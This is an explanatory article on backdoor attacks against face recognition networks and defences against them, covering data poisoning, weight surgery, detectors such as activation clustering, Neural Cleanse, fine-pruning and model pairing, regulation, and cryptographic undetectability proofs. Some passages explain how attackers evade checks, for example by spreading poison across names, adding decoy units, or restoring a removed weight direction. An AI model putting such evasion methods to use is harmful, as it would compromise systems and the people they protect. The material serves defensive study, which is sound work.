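Older attacks on enrolment need more preparation for each attacker. In a morphing attack, Julia enrols with a picture that blends her face with Tom's, so the system accepts both of them without any trigger. The blend has to include every person who wants to get in. UniID, a related attack that uses a disguise at enrolment, almost entirely stopped working with ten attackers. Asking for a second picture would be less effective against a morph, because Julia resembles the blend. Taking the enrolment picture on the spot, instead of accepting a file, would prevent her from submitting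 a digital blend.

Controlling enrolment doesn't protect against every backdoor. Even if Maria's enrolment is genuine, Tom can pass as her by holding up a triggered photograph of her to a backdoored antispoofer. He can also pass as her if someone has edited the extractor's weights so that it treats the two of them as the same person. In both cases, the operator has to find the backdoor in the network or prevent it during training.

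## Protecting the training data and the training run

A developer can check the pictures when they arrive, count them before training, and watch for unusual behaviour while the network trains. These checks depend on an honest developer, because a dishonest contractor who runs the training can skip them.

### Where the pictures and labels come from

Published hashes let a developer reject swapped pictures, but exact matching also rejects many harmless ones that websites have resized. A perceptual hash, which summarises how a picture looks instead of its exact bytes, would still match after resizing. It might also still match after someone adds a small patch, so it is better at detecting a different face than at detecting a trigger added to the right face.

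A developer can also download the pictures once, record their hashes and train only on that copy. This protects against later changes, but not against poison that was already there.

Restricting which names each person can assign to pictures would stop some insiders. When Wenger and colleagues let the attacker add pictures of only ten people, the attacker labelled the poisoned pictures with the name of one of the other 65 people in the training set. Labelling software that accepted only those ten names from the attacker would have prevented this, although the attacker could still have targeted one of the ten. A second reviewer would help catch false names, because the face visibly doesn't match the name. Recording who added each picture also helps, because a developer who finds one poisoned image can then remove everything from the same account.

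The starting weights need checks too. Abbasi and colleagues consider data filters effective against many attacks that use patches and false labels, but edits to a network's weights may leave no trace in the training data. To guard against such edits, they recommend checking where a model file came from and whether anyone has altered it. A matching hash shows that the developer has the file the supplier published, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that the supplier planted.

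### Counting the images under each name

Poison-label attacks usually put many people's pictures under one name. The smallest attack that backdoored an extractor trained on MS1MV2 used 2,900 poisoned images, a poison rate of 0.0005. That many would give the target more than 40 times the average number of pictures, so counting the pictures under each name would expose the attack.

Le Roux and colleagues recommend training extractors on large datasets with many people and limiting the number of pictures per person. With a cap of $c$ pictures in a dataset of $N$, the poison rate under any one name can't exceed

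$$\beta_{\max} = \frac{c}{N}.$$

Capping each name in MS1MV2 at 200 images limits a single name to 0.000034 of the dataset, about a third of the poisoning rate at which the attack failed. The cap could be as high as 580 images, more than eight times the average per name, without letting a single name exceed the rate at which the attack failed.

Deleting pictures at random reduces the number of poisoned pictures but not their share. If the developer cuts that target's pictures to 200, about 195 will still be poisoned. It is safer to inspect any identity with unusually many pictures and remove it completely if the faces don't match.

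Capping the number of pictures per person protects small datasets much less. In the 2017 experiments with sunglasses, the poisoned pictures increased the target's total by only about an eighth. Each training pass drew just 90 pictures per person, which worked somewhat like a cap, but this didn't stop the attack because the share of the target's pictures that were poisoned stayed the same.

A cap on pictures per person does not stop clean-label poisoning if the attacker alters pictures already under the target's name. A target with 68 pictures still has 68 after the attacker adds a trigger to 20 of them. This matters little so far for large extractors, because the patch trigger with correct labels produced a match in at most 7.3% of triggered pairs. It matters more for a small network that identifies people from a fixed group, where Dao and colleagues got some attacks to work by altering only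 10% of the target's pictures.

### Filters that use the network's activations

Some filters train a network on the suspect data and then examine how it represents each picture. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a poisoned network recognises a genuine picture of Maria by her face and a poisoned one by the sunglasses. The network names both as Maria, but the numbers in its last hidden layer should differ.

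Activation clustering collects the network's internal activations for every training picture and groups them by label. It compresses each set of activations to a few dimensions, then splits each group into two clusters. This step always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the developer needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. A clean group tends to split roughly in half, while a poisoned group tends to split into a large cluster of genuine pictures and a small cluster of poisoned ones. The developer can also measure how well separated the clusters are, or train a new network without one cluster and check how it classifies the omitted pictures.

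The clusters separated poisoned examples from genuine ones more than 99% of the time on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the separation fails for subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10 pictures.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for outliers instead of clusters. For each label, they find the direction $v$ in which the network's features vary most and give picture $x_i$ the score

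$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the picture's features and $\bar R$ is the average for that label. They delete the pictures with the highest scores and retrain from scratch. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned pictures added to a category of 5,000 were enough for a backdoor. After the filter, triggered pictures fooled the retrained network within one percentage point as often as they fooled a clean one.

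The mathematics guarantees a separation if the averages of the clean and poisoned features are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the pictures under that label, which must be below half, and $\sigma$ limits how widely the features spread in any direction. The averages must be about 4.5$\sigma$ apart if 30% of the pictures are poisoned and about 11$\sigma$ apart if 5% are, so a smaller share of poison is certain to be detected only if the trigger is stronger.

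Both filters have trouble with face datasets. They rely on poison being the minority under its label, but in the attack with 2,900 images it makes up 98% of the target's pictures. A rule that discards the smaller cluster would delete the target's real photographs and keep the poison. The spectral filter also needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures per label, and it removes 1.5 times that number from every label, including clean ones. A developer who allows for 20 poisoned pictures per person would delete 30 of the average person's 68 pictures.

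Wenger and colleagues tested both filters on pictures of their ten volunteers with real accessories. Activation clustering flagged between 41% and 54% of the poisoned pictures on average, depending on the object, but it also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones. The spectral filter flagged 41% to 45% of the poisoned pictures, and retraining without the flagged pictures lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%.

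They say clustering failed because the units that respond to clean faces overlap with those that respond to faces with the objects, since networks have already learned to recognize sunglasses and scarves. The set-up may also have contributed. The target had roughly 140 poisoned pictures and only about 54 ordinary ones, so the poisoned pictures were again in the majority. The filters might work better against fewer of them.

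Clean-label poison can defeat the spectral filter even when it is in the minority. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) introduced poisoned pictures that look like the target but have features close to those of someone else wearing the trigger. In a test on ordinary objects, the filter was given the category that contained the poison and flagged 135 of its 800 pictures. In most runs, it flagged none of the 100 poisoned ones.

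### Detectors that examine the picture itself

Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (2022), in *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition*, used that same clean-label attack to test a defence for face recognition networks. They trained a separate network to detect poisoned pictures, using about 100,000 poisoned celebrity photographs and a similar number of clean ones. The defence adds random noise to each picture the detector flags, adding more the further the picture is from the average for its label. The face network then trains on the noisy version, so the developer doesn't have to discard the picture.

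The test covered 12 people from LFW, and the attacker wanted the network to identify Colin Powell as George W. Bush when a patch was present. The detector classified more than 99% of pictures correctly, even when it was trained on pictures of objects instead of faces. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 100% to at most 20% and lowered accuracy by no more than 2.4%. When Zelenkova and colleagues instead added noise to all of Bush's pictures, the attack stopped working, but accuracy in a two-way test dropped to 50%, the same as guessing.

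The remaining 20% may have little to do with the backdoor. In the 12-person test, an untampered network already misidentified 21% of Powell's ordinary pictures as Bush. More importantly, the researchers chose AlexNet, an old design, because the attack always worked on it. When they retrained every layer of a ResNet, the attack succeeded only 5.6% of the time, even with no defence. The detector was also trained on pictures poisoned by the same method it later had to detect, and there is no reason to expect it to flag an ordinary pair of sunglasses as poison.

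A general vision-language model, which can describe a picture in words, can be used to look for poisoned pictures without examples of the attack. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, showed each picture to five such models and asked about patches, unnatural makeup, accessories that looked digitally inserted, and other signs of tampering. They counted a picture as poisoned if at least three models flagged something suspicious. The researchers read the answers and recorded the votes themselves.

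They tested 100 pictures from each dataset. Ten of the PubFig pictures and 17 of the LFW pictures were poisoned.

| Model | Poison caught, PubFig | Clean pictures flagged, PubFig | Poison caught, LFW | Clean pictures flagged, LFW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-3 | 80% | 13.3% | 100% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 38.9% | 100% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 47.8% | 100% | 7.2% |
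| o4-mini-high | 100% | 1.1% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 5.6% | 100% | 1.2% |

The vote caught all 27 poisoned faces, but with so small a sample, the true detection rate could be as low as 87%. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on the faces, so the other four models only added false alarms. At the vote's error rates, a developer who screened all of MS1MV2 would send 29 million queries and wrongly flag between 70,000 and 320,000 clean pictures. Newer models may well be more accurate than these 2025 models, but they could not detect tampering in a photograph of somebody wearing real sunglasses, because it contains no sign of any.

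Wahida and colleagues also repair the flagged pictures. They adjust the pixels until a classifier trained only on clean data gives the right name, and they report success in every case, with no change in the classifier's answers on a sample of clean pictures. However, the method could change a pixel by more than half the full brightness range, and much smaller changes can make a network output almost any name. The success rate therefore doesn't show that the trigger is gone, or that a network trained on the repaired pictures would have no backdoor. The repair also requires a clean classifier and the correct name. A developer may have both, but the correct name isn't available when a door camera is identifying someone.

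### Removing the people a network learns fastest

Early Identity Pruning, a defence that Le Roux and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs neither a separate detector nor trusted data. It relies on their observation that an extractor trained from scratch typically learns to match faces with the trigger before it learns to match ordinary faces, because a coloured patch is a simpler clue than the shape of a face.

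During training, the extractor still has an output for each person in the dataset, so the software can check whether it names each picture correctly. The defence works as follows:

1. For each person, count how many pictures the network has processed and how many it has named correctly.
2. After 500 batches, divide the second number by the first to get an accuracy for each person.
3. Remove the person with the highest accuracy from the training data, along with all the pictures under that name.
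4. Reset the counts and continue training. Repeat every 500 batches until ten people are gone.

(The published pseudocode selects the lowest accuracy in step 3, but this must be a slip, because the text and the comments both describe removing the best-recognised person.)

With batches of 1,024 pictures, the tenth removal comes at batch 5,000, before the network has finished its first pass through MS1MV2. If the poisoned name is among the ten removed, the network still has most of its training left to forget the trigger.

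Le Roux and colleagues tested the defence on GhostFaceNet, IRSE50, MobileFaceNet, ResNet50 and RobFaceNet. In all five, the attack success rate had fallen to zero by batch 3,000, so at most six removals were needed. The finished extractors performed about as well as ones trained normally. Wrongly removing nine people from a dataset of 85,000 people loses only about 600 of its 5.8 million pictures.

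The ranking could be less reliable when the poisoned name stands out less. The average person appears only about six times in 500 batches, and someone who appears once and is named correctly scores 100%. As the network improves, more people will reach a perfect score by luck and could be removed before the poisoned name.

The defence also assumes training from scratch. If a developer continues training an extractor that already recognises most of the people in the data, its accuracy on them may be high from the start, while it still has to learn the trigger. The poisoned name would then no longer be the one learned fastest.

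### Poison spread over many names

Caps and Early Identity Pruning are both designed to detect a single unusual name, so an attacker has a reason to spread poisoned pictures across many names. Le Roux and colleagues had created All-to-One backdoors by shuffling the names on 5% of the pictures. In MS1MV2, 5% spread evenly is three or four poisoned pictures per person, too few for any sensible cap to exclude.

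Early Identity Pruning would probably fail against this poison too. The network can't predict a random name from a patch, so it keeps getting the poisoned pictures wrong and its accuracy doesn't rise for any person. The defence would remove ten innocent people from the training data and leave the poison in place.

A developer could use an older extractor from a trusted source to compare each picture with the others under the same name. A patched photograph of Ahmed labelled as an actor should fail to match the actor's pictures. In the system tests, a small patch rarely caused errors in clean extractors, though glasses over the eyes caused many more. This check would not catch poisoned pictures with correct labels, and none of these studies tested it as a defence.

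### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate them. Their providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. The article doesn't prescribe particular checks, such as hashes or caps.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric ones. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that this date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Once those standards are published, providers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the law, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

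Many face recognition systems will remain outside the high-risk rules. Annex III exempts systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, which probably covers Maria's door and most phones. The rules also don't apply to systems on the market before December 2027 unless their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. An extractor with a backdoor could therefore stay in use for years without Article 15 requiring anyone to look for the backdoor.

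The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Its 2025 report *Adversarial Machine Learning* describes backdoor poisoning and lists possible defences, including cleaning the training data and inspecting the finished model. The report doesn't set a test that a face recognition network must pass.

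## Finding and removing a backdoor in a finished network

Suppose the firm that installs Maria's door buys a finished extractor without the training data, so it can't use the checks on training pictures. It has the weights, some clean photographs of its own and a computer. With these it can try to detect a backdoor, and it can try to make any backdoor harmless. Either can succeed without the other, since retraining may remove a backdoor that nobody knew about, and a buyer who detects one may be unable to remove it.

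### The smallest pattern that leads to each name

Making a clean classifier identify everybody as one person, say Maria, takes a large change to the pictures, but if the classifier has a backdoor for Maria, a change the size of the trigger is enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues turned this difference into a test in their 2019 paper *Neural Cleanse*.

The software tries every name $t$ in turn. It searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that together make the network $f$ give that name to all the buyer's clean pictures $x$:

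$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_x \ell\big(t,\, f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term is small when the network outputs $t$, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels. The software adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the pictures. The buyer doesn't need any pictures that contain the real trigger.

This produces one pattern per name, and the software then looks for a name whose pattern is unusually small. It takes the median pattern size and the typical distance from that median:

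$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|\,s_t - \text{median}(s)\,|}{1.4826 \times \text{median distance from the median}}$$

Suppose the median pattern size is 100 pixels and half of the sizes are within 12 pixels of that. A name whose pattern has only 23 pixels has an index of 77 / 17.8, or 4.3. Wang and colleagues flag any name with an unusually small pattern and an index above 2.

The method was tested on six backdoored networks, four of which recognised faces. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below 2. One of the backdoored networks was a DeepID network with 1,283 names and a white square of 5 × 5 pixels as its trigger. The search found a pattern of about 23 pixels in the same corner as the square. It took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unpromising names early.

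The full search also flagged 23 names in that network that had no backdoor. If pattern sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of 1,283 names would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance, so a threshold of 2 is loose for a long list of names.

An attacker can make the outlier harder to find by using a larger trigger, which needs a larger pattern, although Wang and colleagues still detected triggers that covered up to 39% of the picture in the DeepID network. A One-to-One backdoor, which works for only one impostor, is also harder to find. No single pattern works on everybody, so the software would have to test every pair of names. At 14.6 seconds per search, 1,283 names would take about 278 days on the same processor. Wang and colleagues suggested a way to test groups of names together but didn't evaluate it.

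### From a pattern to a pair of sunglasses

Neural Cleanse finds patterns of clustered coloured pixels, which may not help a guard know what to look for. In two of the face networks, the pattern was less than a fifth of the size of the real trigger and appeared in a different place.

Raj and colleagues added a second step to recover wearable objects. They first use 200 clean pictures to search for a pattern with few edges, so that it has solid areas of colour instead of scattered dots. Then they compare the pattern with pictures of 50 accessories. For each accessory, the software finds the position and size that best match the pattern, pastes the accessory onto clean faces at that position and size, and counts how many faces the network misidentifies.

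The table shows how often an accessory of the right type and colour was among the five best candidates. The brute-force method skips the first step and pastes every accessory at many positions and sizes.

| Test | Two-step search | Brute force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One accessory as trigger, 50 candidates | 74% | 56% |
| One accessory, 101 unrelated objects added | 68% | 38% |
| Two accessories worn together | 20% | 0% |

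The 20% figure understates how well the search for pairs did, because the combinations it found fooled the network on 89% of faces on average. A buyer who ran the search would learn that something was wrong with the network, but might tell guards to look for the wrong hat.

The method is much less reliable at detecting whether a network has a backdoor at all. In a test on ten clean and ten backdoored DeepID networks, it flagged 94% of the backdoored ones and half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues interpret the false alarms as backdoors that training had created by accident. That may be true, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between suppliers. If one network in 100 has a planted backdoor, fewer than one in 50 of the flagged networks would have one. The accessories were also all digital, so it is unclear how well the search recovers an object that the network learned from real photographs.

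### Why an extractor has nothing to search for

Both methods need a list of names to test, and the finished extractor at Maria's door doesn't have one.

The buyer could look for a different kind of shortcut, a small pattern that gives all strangers similar embeddings. A network with an All-to-One backdoor should have one. But the search would produce only one pattern, and without patterns for other names to compare it with, the buyer couldn't tell whether it was suspiciously small. FIBA, the mask attack on clean extractors, shows that untampered networks have such patterns too.

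The extractor's developers can run Neural Cleanse before they delete the output layer. At 14.6 seconds per name, checking 85,000 names would take about two weeks on one processor of the kind used in 2019. The check could reveal poison that someone had slipped into their data under one name, but it wouldn't protect a buyer from dishonest developers.

### Pruning and retraining

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without first finding it. Liu and colleagues had noticed that some units in a backdoored DeepID network are inactive on clean faces and respond only to the trigger, so a buyer can find candidates for removal with clean pictures alone. The method works as follows:

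1. Run clean pictures through the network and record the average activity of each unit in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the least active unit, then the next, and check the accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as four percentage points.
4. Retrain the remaining network on clean pictures to recover the lost accuracy.

An attacker who expects pruning can first remove the inactive units, train the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then put the inactive units back as decoys. Pruning alone failed on a face network attacked this way, because accuracy on clean faces had fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor stopped working. Retraining on clean faces works better here because they activate the same units as the trigger, so retraining changes those units.

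| Network | Attack success before | After retraining only | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces, sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Faces, with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4%, 97.7% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

Fine-pruning completely removed the face backdoor, but so did retraining without any pruning. The evidence that pruning helps comes from speech and traffic signs.

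Retraining alone doesn't always work on faces either. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same collection of faces, and retraining on clean pictures lowered the attack's success rate only from 97.2% to 95.1%. They made one pass through a tenth of the training data, whereas Liu and colleagues continued until the network stopped improving. Wang and colleagues had also poisoned at least 10% of the training data, so their backdoor may have been more firmly established. A buyer can't tell which case applies, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, which the buyer doesn't have.

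Knowing an approximate trigger helps a lot. Wang and colleagues added the pattern they had found with Neural Cleanse to a fifth of the retraining pictures and kept the correct names. After the same single pass, the attack success rate was 6.7%, and clean accuracy had risen from 97.5% to 97.9%. The approach still worked when the pattern looked little like the real trigger. In the network with the largest mismatch, the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.7%.

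Fine-pruning doesn't depend on a fixed list of names, so a buyer could apply it to an extractor and measure accuracy on pairs of photographs. But the retraining step needs labelled pictures of many people. If the buyer retrains the extractor on only a few hundred employees, it might lose some of its ability to tell strangers apart.

### Comparing the weights with clean networks

An extractor has no names to search through, so Unnervik and Marcel (2022) examined its weights instead in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*. The buyer trains several clean networks of the same design, works out how their weights usually vary, and checks whether the purchased network's weights fall outside that range.

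They chose the layer that produces the embedding. In an earlier small test, described in Unnervik's thesis, retraining on poisoned faces had mainly changed weights near the network's output. In FaceNet, this layer has 512 × 1,792 weights, which they treated as 1,792 lists of 512 numbers. They compressed each list to 76 numbers, keeping 95% of the variation, and modelled the compressed lists from 18 clean networks as a mixture of 1,792 bell-shaped clusters. They score a new network by how probable its weights are under this model.

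The test used 12 other clean networks and 22 with One-to-One backdoors, whose triggers ranged from a small white square to a large flower. The scores separated the two groups perfectly.

The task was easier than the one most buyers face. All the networks started from the same published weights, and Unnervik and Marcel retrained only the last layers, so every backdoor had to be in or near the layer they examined. The shared starting weights probably also explain why the best description had exactly one cluster for each list of weights, since each list had stayed close to its starting values. Two networks trained from scratch would differ far more. The buyer also needs the clean version of the training data. The buyer may be able to get it if the supplier names a public dataset and a public starting network, but can then train the network without the supplier and may have little reason to buy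 it.

### Asking a second network

*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* introduces *model pairing*, a way to detect backdoors without examining the weights. The door sends each picture to two extractors from different sources and checks whether their embeddings represent the same face. If Tom's trigger makes one extractor produce Maria's embedding, the other should still produce Tom's.

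The two outputs aren't directly comparable, because each extractor arranges faces in its own way and may use a different number of values. A single linear layer translates between them:

$$e_{\text{translated}} = W e_{\text{probe}} + c$$

The buyer trains $W$ and $c$ on ordinary faces so that the translated embedding points in the same direction as the other extractor's embedding of the same picture. About 13,000 faces without names were enough, and training took seconds on a home computer. At the door, a low cosine similarity between the two embeddings raises an alarm.

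The experiments paired backdoored FaceNets with either another FaceNet or InsightFace, a public extractor trained on different data. All the backdoors were One-to-One. The table shows the share of triggered pictures that raised no alarm, by the false alarm rate the operator accepts on ordinary faces. In all six rows, the second network's output is translated and the backdoored FaceNet's embedding is left unchanged.

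| Trigger | Second network | Missed, 0.1% of ordinary faces flagged | Missed, 1% flagged | Missed, 5% flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkerboard on the cheek | Clean InsightFace | 75.6% | 36.6% | 1.9% |
| Checkerboard on the cheek | Clean FaceNet | 14.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Checkerboard on the cheek | FaceNet with another backdoor | 76.5% | 31.2% | 2.0% |
| Small square | Clean InsightFace | 80.0% | 33.2% | 4.9% |
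| Small square | Clean FaceNet | 47.4% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| Small square | FaceNet with another backdoor | 42.9% | 12.2% | 3.6% |

When the researchers translated in the other direction, from the backdoored FaceNet to InsightFace, they missed 49.3% of the checkerboard pictures at the 1% setting and 12.8% at the 5% setting. Catching 87.2% of them therefore means stopping about one ordinary visitor in 20. At a door with 400 entries a day, that is about 20 false alarms, enough that a guard may start waving people through.

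An alarm also doesn't prove there is a backdoor. At the 5% setting, pairs of clean networks disagreed on 13% to 31% of the pictures with triggers, because the pattern interfered with recognition.

The second network doesn't have to be clean, as the rows with two backdoored networks show, but it must not have the same backdoor. The paper describes this as unlikely when the networks come from different suppliers. It may be more likely in face recognition, because many developers train on copies of the same few public datasets. If two companies download the same poisoned copy of MS1MV2, both extractors could learn to map patched faces to the same actor's region, and they would then agree. A buyer should check that the two networks come from different suppliers and were trained on different data. To tell which network caused an alarm, the buyer also needs an independent reason to trust one of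 them.

STRIP (2019) and related detectors need only one network. They alter each incoming picture, for instance by blending in other pictures, and flag it if the network's answer stays the same, because a strong trigger tends to force the same result despite the changes. To evade this check, FIDA makes its triggered embeddings unstable.

### Edited weights with no trigger

Weight surgery edits an extractor's last layer to hide one person or merge two. It needs no trigger, so methods that search for triggers or remove them from pictures don't work against it.

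The edit leaves a trace in the weights. Flattening the embeddings removes one direction from the layer's possible outputs, so a layer that could produce 512 independent directions now produces 511. Random variation in training makes a missing direction very unlikely in an unedited network, and a standard matrix calculation reveals it.

Zehavi and colleagues, who devised both the attack and this check, also describe how to evade the check. FaceNet's last layer receives 1,792 numbers and outputs 512, so many combinations of its inputs have no effect on its output. The attacker connects one of these combinations to the missing output direction. The count returns to 512, but the restored direction carries no information about the hidden person, so by their analysis the attack still works.

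A buyer who has the public network that the supplier claims to have fine-tuned can subtract its last-layer weights from those of the supplier's network. Honest fine-tuning changes the weights in many independent ways, while hiding one person changes them in only one, even after this repair. But an attacker could make the comparison look normal by fine-tuning the layer before editing it.

Model pairing might detect a merger. If the edited network places Tom halfway between his correct embedding and Maria's, and the second network places him correctly, the two networks' embeddings of Tom are 45° apart in the ideal case, with a similarity of about 0.71. A full switch to Maria's embedding would produce a much stronger disagreement, and nobody has tested whether the weaker one is enough to detect a merger.

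### What the proofs of undetectability cover

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. One of their two main results covers buyers who can only query the network, and the other covers buyers who can also read its weights.

The first result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature to confirm who sent it. The attacker adds a signature checker to the network. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it sets the network's output when the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. The proof assumes only that some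 functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which most of cryptography also relies on. The proof doesn't guarantee that the checker stays hidden from someone who examines the weights.

The second result does, but only for very simple networks with one hidden layer, such as

$$f(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ at random, and training adjusts only the $w_i$. A dishonest trainer chooses $g_i$ that look random but have a hidden regularity. Adding a secret pattern to $x$ then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and flips the answer. A test that could efficiently distinguish these numbers from honestly random ones would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, so a buyer with all the weights and the training data probably still could not detect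 the backdoor.

Face extractors have dozens of layers, and training adjusts all of them. The second proof doesn't cover such networks, so it doesn't show that a buyer who examines a face extractor's weights must fail to find a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. The first proof is more relevant, because some operators use face recognition through an online service and never see the weights. No amount of testing would assure them that the service has no backdoor.

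Tom would have trouble using such a backdoor at a door camera, though, because a signature depends on exact values and a camera never records exactly the same pixels twice. Error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some disturbance, but a service that accepts uploaded image files is a much easier target.

Both proofs concern an attacker who runs the training or edits the network. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that an attacker who can only add falsely labelled pictures is less able to hide a backdoor. If training on the poisoned examples taught the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can train their own recogniser in the same way. Kaneko's experiments used language models, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of network. It has little practical value to a buyer, because an attack on a large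 extractor takes thousands of poisoned pictures and a buyer normally has none, though the door's log might contain one after a break-in.

### Making a backdoor harmless without finding it

If detection can fail, a buyer may prefer to treat every network as suspect. Wang and colleagues tried this on a traffic-sign network that had a backdoor for each of its 43 labels, where no label stood out. They retrained it against the patterns found for all the labels, and the average attack success rate fell to 2.8%. A face classifier could be treated the same way, but this would require a search for every name.

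Further training isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that the usual training procedure doesn't change its weights, though a buyer who tried to retrain such a network would notice that they weren't changing.

The buyer can also demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. Cryptographic methods can provide this proof, but they greatly increase the supplier's work. The buyer would also have to supply or verify the random numbers used in training, since in the second construction the attacker tampers only with these.

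Another defence runs the network on several copies of each picture, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this cancels any backdoor whose trigger changes the picture much less than the noise does. It could work against a faint pattern in an uploaded file, but not against sunglasses, because noise strong enough to hide them would also make the wearer's face unrecognisable.
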